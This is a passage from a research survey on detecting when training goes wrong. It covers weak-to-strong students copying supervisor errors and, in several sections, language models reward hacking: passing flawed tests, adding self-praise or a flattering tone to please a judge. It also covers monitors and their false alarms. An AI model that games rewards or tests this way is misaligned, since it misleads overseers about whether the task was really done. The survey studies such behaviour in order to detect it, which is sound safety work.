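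The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks in a run. If a monitor checks a healthy run 100 times, and each check independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If 20 of 100 runs have an onset and the monitor catches 18 of them in time, it will also raise an alarm in about 69 of the 80 healthy runs, so only about one in five flagged runs would have an onset.

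The trait-direction monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints. At that rate, a safe run with 100 independent checks would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true chance would be lower. How much lower depends on the signal, so experimenters should count false alarms per run as well as per check. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 87% to about 4% if checks were independent, but it helps much less when false alarms cluster.

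### A forecast tested on new runs

One test on simulated robots meets most of these conditions. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained controllers with a reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. In some runs these estimates explode. A guard stops the run when the critic's loss or average estimate passes a fixed limit, and that stop serves as the onset.

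The signal is how fast the logarithm of the average estimate grows between steps 5,000 and 15,000. The team chose this window using a first batch of 32 runs and kept it for all later runs. They scored each run with a model fitted only to the other runs on the same task.

| | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped by step 80,000 | 31 of 64 | 11 of 32 |
| AUC of early growth | 0.78 | 0.98 |
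| AUC of inactive units in the critic | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Average error in predicted stopping step | 7,850 | 3,130 |
| Error when always predicting the median step | 11,310 | 9,430 |

EleutherAI used AUC, a ranking measure on which chance gives 0.5. Inactive units, which researchers often watch for as a sign of trouble, gave no useful warning here. The last row is a version of the clock, which early growth beat on both tasks.

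Most of the two-legged runs that the guard had not stopped by step 80,000 were still getting worse, so Bu and colleagues also used a statistic that treats such runs as unfinished rather than safe. It gave almost the same values as the AUC. They then tested the signal as a rule for aborting runs whose early growth is too fast. Even after subtracting the full compute budget of every wrongly aborted run, the rule saved 9.9% of the computation on held-out two-legged runs, and it also saved some in live use. However, the threshold had to be set separately for each task, and the signal scored lower on later batches of two-legged runs than on the batch used to choose the window.

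### How reward hacking differs from copying

The best-developed test case for warning signals in language models is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a flawed reward without doing the intended task. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for students that copy a weak supervisor.

Training on a wrong label pushes the student towards a specific wrong answer, even one it would never have produced itself. A flawed reward only scores responses the model tries, so the model has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it, and when that happens depends heavily on chance. An exploit that works on many prompts can then spread quickly, whereas a student trained on labels may copy different kinds of supervisor error at different times.

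Reward hacking is also easier to recognise than copying, because code that replaces its own tests looks unusual, while a copied error looks like any other wrong answer. Results on reward hacking therefore show how to run a test, but they probably overstate how well a detector of copying would do.

### Dating the onset in CHERRL

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a training environment with a known flaw in the reward. One language-model judge scores each response against a list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus if the response has a particular feature:

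flawed reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, praise for the response itself, and a fixed layout. For each feature, the team trained Qwen3-4B on the flawed reward twice, once on VerInstruct (following instructions) and once on HealthBench (health questions). Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

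For each pair of thresholds, the onset is the first step at which the mean gap between flawed and clean reward and the share of the highest-scoring responses containing the feature both reach their thresholds, after averaging over five steps. The gap threshold is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the share threshold is 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%, which makes 12 pairs. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all responses earned the bonus. The reference onset is the most common of the 12 resulting steps.

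| Run | Reference onset | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

Most of these onsets are sharp, but the layout run shows that the date can depend heavily on how onset is defined. Neither condition requires the clean reward to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut spreads. The student's real performance may start to decline earlier or later.

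Five of the paper's authors also labelled 120 responses from four of the runs, without knowing the training step or the reward. They rated the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.90. This shows that people can recognise these shortcuts consistently, although agreement among outsiders would be stronger support than agreement among the people who designed the experiment.

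The team then tested whether several detectors could find the onset without access to the clean reward. Their own agent, RHDA, compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it occurs and narrows down the onset step. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same logs. Two simpler monitors read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, and one also received the flawed scores.

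| Detector | Total distance from the six onsets (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
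| Reasoning monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The distances for the last two detectors cover only the three runs in which they found hacking. RHDA did best, and 82 of its 120 steps of error came from the layout run, where the onset is uncertain. Some large errors occurred because a detector mistook another change for the shortcut. In the HealthBench self-praise run, for example, Claude Code with Haiku mistook longer answers for the shortcut and put the onset at step 158 instead of 460.

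These scores measure how well a detector can date hacking afterwards. RHDA could read the whole log, so its choice of step 86 for an onset at step 91 was a five-step error rather than advance warning. Wang and colleagues also left the two runs without hacking out of the comparison, so the results include no false-alarm rate. A live test would run each detector repeatedly during training, give it only the log up to the current step, and record its first alarm in each of the eight runs.

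### A 40-step lead and what it leads

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured a lead time in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the model could cheat in three known ways. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it worked. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score is the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well.

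Averaged over runs, the score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking, defined as at least 25% of responses in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The score also gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, those with high scores reached an average of 37% within 20 steps, while checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached 25%.

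That comparison is good evidence that the score predicts hacking. The 40-step lead is weaker evidence, because Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and did not set it using separate runs. They also report no false-alarm rate, and an average curve can hide runs in which the alarm came late.

The lead also depends on which event counts as the onset. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Real performance therefore began to fall about 24 steps before the score crossed its threshold. For copying, the corresponding event is the turn, and a signal with this timing would have come too late to warn of it.

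Another of their experiments shows why false alarms can be hard to define. At step 180, they switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the warning score stayed near 0.73. That score would be a false alarm if judged only by how often the model was hacking, but when they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

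"Early" can also mean early within a single response. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is about detecting a hack while the model is still writing, which gives no lead time in training steps. GRIFT likewise separates hacking responses from genuine ones but doesn't forecast how common hacking will become.

### Forecasting the onset before training

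A developer could also try to predict the onset of hacking before starting a run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Its main experiments use programming problems in which the model can write its own, easier tests.

SimHack does not simulate the model's parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else, estimated by sampling from the model before training. It then repeats two operations:

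1. Select prompts in the order set by the training plan and draw random responses from the stored probabilities.
2. Adjust the probabilities for all prompts according to which responses earned more reward than others on the same prompt.

The second operation works on the logarithms of the odds. Suppose a prompt starts with probabilities of 0.20 for a correct response, 0.01 for a hack and 0.79 for anything else. If simulated training adds 1 to the score for correct responses and 4 to the score for hacks, their relative weights become 0.20e, 0.01e⁴ and 0.79, or about 0.54, 0.55 and 0.79. The probability of a hack rises from 1% to 29%. SimHack learns the size of such changes from a few real runs, including how a hack on one prompt affects the others.

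Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, then used it to predict the onset for eight training plans with Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they estimated each plan's median onset from five real runs of that plan. The table gives the relative error against five other real runs, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Training plan | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
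| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the plans from earliest to latest onset more accurately than real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Real runs can do worse than a simulation because onset varies widely between repeats of the same plan, which makes the median of five runs unreliable. The two methods did almost equally well on the 20th percentile of onset times, which matters more to a cautious developer.

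The zeros in the first row may not reflect skill. When a run never reaches 50% hacking, the evaluation records its last step as the onset, so both methods would score perfectly if nearly all the runs stayed below 50%. Without the first row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. Treating runs that stay below 50% as unfinished, as Bu and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

The training plan strongly affected the onset of hacking, and a higher rate of hacking before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. Sampling more responses per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, probably because the model finds rare exploits sooner. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a step with 256 responses has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance. The onset also came 96.6% later on average with four prompt orders that the team chose with SimHack's help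 than with four standard ones.

Fifty per cent is a late onset for a safety monitor, and SimHack requires prompts from the same pool as its reference runs and a way to recognise hacks in them. But its forecast is a demanding baseline for measuring how early a signal warns, because a live signal adds little if it cannot improve on what a developer could have predicted before training.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its hardest questions

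*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* also uses information that training already records, but it ranks checkpoints and raises no alarm. From the 100 steps before a checkpoint, it selects the few per cent of questions on which the model was most uncertain, measured by the lowest average log-probability per token of its own answers. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on those questions. With eight questions per step and a cut-off of 3%, the score is based on about 24 questions.

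The researchers trained three models of about one billion parameters or fewer on three sets of mathematical problems and tested them on four benchmarks. With near-ties counted as wins, the method chose the best checkpoint in 6, 9 and 5 of 12 cases for the three training sets, compared with 4, 2 and 3 for the best alternative on each set. The researchers also used one of the four benchmarks, MATH-500, to choose the percentage of questions, which may make the results look better than they should.

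If the reward came from a weak supervisor's labels, the same score would favour the checkpoint that agrees most with the supervisor on uncertain questions, which may include many that the supervisor labelled wrongly.

### Warning signs that practitioners watch

People who run reinforcement learning have their own warning signs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that most failed runs show trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Besides a rise in badly formatted outputs, the guide recommends watching four quantities:

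| Quantity | What it measures | Suggested sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens | Below 0.10 for about ten steps |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of the rewards within a group of responses | Falls towards zero |
| KL divergence | How far the model has moved from a reference model, usually its starting point | Above about 0.5 |
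| Gradient norm | Size of the parameter gradient | Sudden spikes |

The figure of 30 to 100 steps comes from experience with particular runs. The guide does not include a count of healthy runs that crossed the same thresholds, and Verma calls the thresholds starting points. The claim is also mainly about collapse, in which a model stops exploring and its reward eventually drops. For reward hacking, in which the reward may never drop, the guide relies on a separate judge that the training reward does not influence.

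Controlled results support part of the claim. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models given 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The largest entropy ratio between them grew from 4.3 at step 10 to 12.3 by step 400, which supports watching entropy early. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), entropy and gradient norm also behaved abnormally when training collapsed. But the earliest sign was often a mismatch between the training software and the software that generates responses, which is not among the four quantities above.

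A fixed entropy limit can also raise false alarms. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models how reward changes during training, treats a drop in entropy as comparatively harmless once reward has levelled off but dangerous while reward is still changing. The paper draws this distinction to identify when its own formula stops working, but it applies to alarms as well. Reward spread is similarly ambiguous, since it is zero both when all responses to a prompt fail and when all succeed.

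None of these studies shows that the four quantities warn of copying. A student that becomes more confident in correct labels will have lower entropy and a larger KL divergence from its starting point, just as one that copies errors will.

### What a benchmark for weak labels would need

No public benchmark appears to test whether a signal can predict when a model in weak-to-strong training will stop correcting its supervisor. Building one would require many saved runs on tasks with true labels, which the organisers would withhold for scoring. Some supervisors should be real weak models, because random errors alone would make the test too easy. Thresholds set on some tasks and supervisors would have to work on others.

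The runs would need frequent checkpoints, since accuracy can peak within the first epoch. The organisers would also have to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from chance variation. If 10% of answers change between two checkpoints, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point on 1,000 test questions and 0.3 points on 10,000. Using half of the questions to choose the peak and the other half to measure the fall would avoid the false peaks that Chang and colleagues found.

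Like CHERRL, the benchmark could require both that true accuracy fall by a set amount from its peak and that copying increase on the subset where the supervisor is wrong. It would then date the onset to the peak, using several thresholds to give a range of dates. It should date the start of copying separately, because erosion in Zhong and colleagues' household agents began well before success peaked.

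Testing a detector requires healthy runs as much as declining ones, because healthy runs are needed to measure its false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in 20 healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate per run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 healthy runs with no false alarms. SimHack's collection of 325 runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours, shows that experiments on this scale are feasible with small language models.

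A first test could use the simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, which need little compute. The simulated students needed early stopping with 20,000 weak labels but not with 2,000, so repeating both settings with many random seeds would produce runs known to decline and runs known to stay healthy. A signal that failed on these runs would be a poor candidate for larger models, but one that succeeded would still need to be tested on a real supervisor's errors.

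## Acting on a warning, and what no signal shows

A developer who gets a warning can stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint, withhold the supervision that seems harmful, or buy trusted labels to check the warning. Buying labels costs money, and the other responses can produce a worse student if the warning is false.

### Stopping and going back

Zhong and colleagues tried several responses on their agents, which overtook their supervisors and then declined. Besides the household tasks, they used simulated online shopping and science experiments. One rule stopped training the first time the student's success on its training tasks fell from one block of five updates to the next. Another stopped it when that success reached the supervisor's level. For comparison, they chose checkpoints by success on the test tasks, which a developer could not normally do. The table gives average success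 over the three sets of tasks.

| Response | Qwen student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Stop at the supervisor's level | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Stop at the first dip in training success | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Stop before the first dip in test success | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| Best checkpoint by test success | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Withhold conflicting supervision | 65.7% | 66.2% |

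Stopping at the first dip in training success recovered 1.5 of the 4.9 points that the Qwen student had lost since its best checkpoints. The whole gain came from online shopping, where this rule stopped training at the best checkpoint. On the household tasks, stopping early gave 79.8% success, slightly below the 80.7% that the student reached without stopping.

The rule gave a clear false alarm for the Gemma student on the science experiments, where success was highest at the end of training. A temporary dip triggered the rule, which stopped training at 48.3% success instead of 53.9%. A developer could avoid this loss by saving the checkpoint and letting training continue, but would then need a reliable way to choose between the two versions.

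Even the best checkpoint is a compromise, because success peaked at different times on different kinds of task. The Qwen student's best checkpoint for household tasks completed 86.2% of those that involve moving two objects, compared with 94.3% at the end of training. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also undoes only the copying that came after it, and these students had begun to copy well before their peak.

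Some students do not need early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *From Linear to Nonlinear* both describe students that fit every weak label and still outperform their supervisors.

### Withholding supervision

Zhong and colleagues got their best results by continuing training but withholding the supervisor's guidance on successful actions that the supervisor disfavoured. They combined this with the added term that raises the probability of such an action when it falls too low. On every set of tasks, both students finished above the best checkpoint from ordinary training.

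Most of the improvement came from withholding supervision. On the household tasks, this alone raised the Gemma student's final success from 73.7% to 87.0%, and the added term brought it to 88.9%. The result also depended on which supervision was withheld. When the team withheld it wherever the supervisor was uncertain, which doesn't require knowing whether the student succeeded, the Qwen student finished at 74.1%, below the 80.7% it reached with ordinary training.

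The successful version therefore depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. In these simulations, the environment reports the outcome reliably. Suppose instead that a fallible judge decides, and it passes every success plus a fifth of the failures. If the student succeeds in 20% of its attempts, 16 of every 36 attempts the judge passes are failures, and the method would protect the student's mistakes in those 16.

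A developer with a reliable success signal could also use it directly as a reward. Zhong and colleagues tried this with the Qwen student, using a standard reinforcement learning method, and it averaged 60.3%. Their own method reached 65.7% with about a quarter of the computing time, so the supervisor's guidance was still useful.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues apply the same idea to real weak supervisors, with trust functions that score weak labels using the supervisor's activations. These raised the 13B OLMo2 student's accuracy on general knowledge from 74.7% to 80.9%. Simpler filters helped much less. Keeping the labels in which the supervisor was most confident gave 75.1%, and keeping those on which two weak supervisors agreed gave 76.7%. The best method again needed known answers, in this case to train the trust function.

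*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. The method then uses the student's own answer if the prediction is yes and an adjusted weak label otherwise. If the classifier mistakes confident wrong answers for correct ones, the method will reinforce the student's errors.

### When stopping early only hides a change

Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint predates the harmful change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested this for emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. This setting differs from weak-to-strong training because the code was insecure by design rather than through a supervisor's mistakes.

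In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, a checkpoint from before it appeared had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. A checkpoint counted as safe if its answers did not differ significantly from those of a control model trained on secure code. This standard is weak because a small difference can easily fail to reach significance.

The study then gave two of the models instructions designed to bring out harmful behaviour. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

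| Model | Control trained on secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, one instruction | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, range over three instructions | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek-V3.1. In Qwen3-235B, the stopped model behaved much more like the fully trained one than like the control, so stopping mostly hid a change that had already happened. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, since the control gave more misaligned answers than the stopped model under two other instructions. With only two models, the study cannot show what determines whether stopping works.

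In the same way, a student of a weak supervisor might answer the usual test questions correctly at the chosen checkpoint but still copy the supervisor's wrong answers when the wording or context changes. A developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint should therefore test that checkpoint on varied prompts and compare it with the final student and a student trained on true labels.

The right time to stop also varied. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B came at step 24 with one random seed and at step 12 with another. When models learned to give reckless medical advice instead of writing insecure code, 11 of the 12 had their last safe checkpoint within the first four steps, and the other had no safe checkpoint.

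A lower learning rate may help when stopping training is impractical. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the study cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. But in Zhong and colleagues' household tasks, cutting the learning rate to 30% raised the Qwen student's final success rate only from 80.7% to 82.8%.

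### The price of a trusted check

Trusted labels can show whether a warning is right. Suppose a student copies 40% of its supervisor's errors at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a separate sample at each checkpoint, the number of supervisor errors needed per checkpoint is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

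With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 170. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, finding 170 errors takes about 570 randomly chosen trusted labels. At a 5% error rate, it takes 3,400. Smaller changes require many more labels to detect. A rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 supervisor errors, or 5,100 random labels at the 30% error rate.

The developer can reuse one labelled set at every checkpoint, which also makes the test more sensitive because the examples no longer vary. If the student switches from correcting to copying on 20% of the supervisor's errors, and from copying to correcting on 5%, a paired test needs about 85 errors, which takes about 280 randomly chosen labels to find. But repeated checks require a larger sample. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% over 20 comparisons would raise the original requirement of 170 errors to about 320.

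Checking the supervisor's errors separately takes fewer labels than tracking overall accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, the rise in copying from 40% to 55% might lower accuracy from 84.5% to 80%. Detecting that fall with separate random samples would take about 1,130 labels per checkpoint. A developer still needs to measure the student's accuracy on the other examples, because the student may be learning more of the task at the same time.

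The developer could also save money by labeling only the examples on which the student's answer has changed since the last check, because the others cannot have changed its accuracy. In the paired example, four-fifths of the changes are from right to wrong if the student's other answers stay the same, so about 20 labels would be enough to detect the decline. But different answers change each time, so the developer would need experts available during training to provide new labels at every check.

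A developer who can afford many trusted labels may do better to train on them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed prices of $1 for a high-quality label and $0.10 for a weak one. It trained Llama 3 8B on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, then on high-quality labels. With a budget above $1,024, the best plan was to buy only high-quality labels. At the same prices, the 570 labels in the example would cost $570, more than half that budget.

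Trusted labels could take far longer to produce for the tasks that motivate weak-to-strong training. If an expert needs a full day to check one long computer program, 570 labels would take more than two working years. Twenty labels would take about a month, which may be feasible once but not at every checkpoint.

### Copying that starts at once

If a student copies its supervisor's errors from the first training step, there is no change to detect. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a language model on real labelling errors. A trusted check can still reveal the problem because it measures how much the student copies, whether or not that amount is changing. If a student copies 40% of 170 supervisor errors, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

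The disagreement subset can also show immediate copying. Before training, the student agrees with none of the weak labels in this subset, so a rapid rise in agreement would be visible from the start. Without trusted labels, however, the rise could equally mean that the student is learning quickly.

Burns and colleagues warn that immediate copying may become more common, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, which would make human errors easy to reproduce. The present experiments may also make correction look too easy, because the pretraining data probably contained many questions similar to the test tasks. Future models may know things that no one has written down, and weak labels may be less effective at bringing out that knowledge.

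In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer errors, which is somewhat reassuring. But the trend may not hold for human supervisors, because pretraining teaches models to predict human writing, whereas it had not taught those students to imitate small models.

Near-total copying is easy to recognise. If the supervisor is known to be wrong on at least 10% of new examples, a student that agrees with it on 98% of them must be copying its errors on at least 8% of the examples. Partial copying is harder to see, because a student that agrees on 85% could be copying no errors at all.

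### Errors that both models make

The disagreement subset leaves out every supervisor error that the student already made before training. To measure how often models share errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend across 130 models.

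Suppose a supervisor makes 300 errors on such questions, and the student was also wrong on 150 of them before training. If the student's wrong answer matches the supervisor's on 60% of those 150, the disagreement subset leaves out 90 of the supervisor's errors. On a task with only two possible answers, it would leave out all 150, because any two wrong answers would match.

A shared error cannot contribute to a decline if the student makes it throughout training, because the student never got that answer right. A monitor meant only to detect the turn can therefore ignore such errors, but they still matter when judging whether the student is safe to use. A student might also correct a shared error during training and later make it again. A subset fixed before training would miss this, but a second subset fixed at a later checkpoint could catch it.

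Using another AI model to provide the trusted labels does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged the others, it consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.

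If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent forecasts. With ρ at 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. Human experts may therefore be worth their higher price for trusted labels, at least on questions they can judge.

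### Thresholds set on other tasks

An alarm threshold that works on one task may fail on another. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from trait directions, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger model until they refitted it. The usual remedy is to calibrate the signal on tasks with known answers. This can work when the tasks are alike, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues showed by training a trust function on one set of multiple-choice questions and using it on five other sets.

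Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested larger jumps between tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They studied ways of finding out what a model takes to be true, including linear probes trained on easy questions. They did not study training on weak labels, but a calibrated monitor would face the same difficulty. In one test, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but 67% of the time with the 8B version.

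Misleading features also caused errors. Canavan and colleagues took maths problems that each had one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with one at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five. On political statements, almost all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

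A developer can prepare for this by calibrating the threshold on many tasks, including some with deliberately misleading features, and testing it on held-out tasks. This makes a failure less likely, but Canavan and colleagues point out that a method can fail without anyone noticing when nobody has true answers for the task that matters.

### Training against a signal

A signal becomes weaker evidence once a developer trains the student to improve it. For example, the confidence loss would lower agreement with the supervisor even in a student that was confidently wrong, so low agreement after such training is no longer good evidence that the student is correcting the supervisor.

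Choosing between runs has a similar but weaker effect. If a developer tries 20 equally good training methods and keeps the run with the lowest warning score, chance alone will put that score about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. Keeping one signal out of both training and selection would avoid this. The developer could also check the chosen run with trusted labels that weren't used to choose it.

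### Combining signals

Several signals together can be more reliable than one if they fail for different reasons. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found 15 cases in which a model became misaligned or less truthful, but only five in which it became both, so a developer who measured only one would have missed some of the harm. Canavan and colleagues had less success combining many probes, or combining training on easy labelled questions with methods that use no labels. Some combinations worked better when there were misleading features, but none did so reliably.

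Combining signals cannot help when all of them would be the same whether the student was improving or getting worse. In the earlier two-component example, the truth was component A alone, so the student got worse as it learned component B from the supervisor. If the truth were instead A plus 0.5 of B, the student would improve by learning B. Training would be identical in both cases because it uses only the supervisor's answers.

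| Time | Training loss in both cases | True error if the truth is A | True error if the truth is A + 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.139 | 0.041 | 0.264 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Stopping at time 7 is nearly ideal in the first case, but in the second it leaves the student with more than five times the error it would eventually have reached. The loss, the gradients, the student's predictions and its activations are the same in both cases at every step, so no combination of them can show which case applies.

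The same problem arises when judging whether a trained student is better than its supervisor. Li and Cai give an example in which identical predictions fit two different truths. They prove that any method without true labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

A developer can get around this only by using outside knowledge, such as evidence from similar tasks that the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the supervisor. Trusted labels provide such knowledge directly. In Li and Cai's simulations with linear models, 100 to 110 labels were enough to answer the question correctly about 90% of the time, for anywhere from 2 to 256 comparisons, when all the comparisons depended on the same missing information. When they depended on unrelated information, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256. Neighbouring checkpoints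 of one student are usually similar, so comparing them may require closer to 110 labels than 749.
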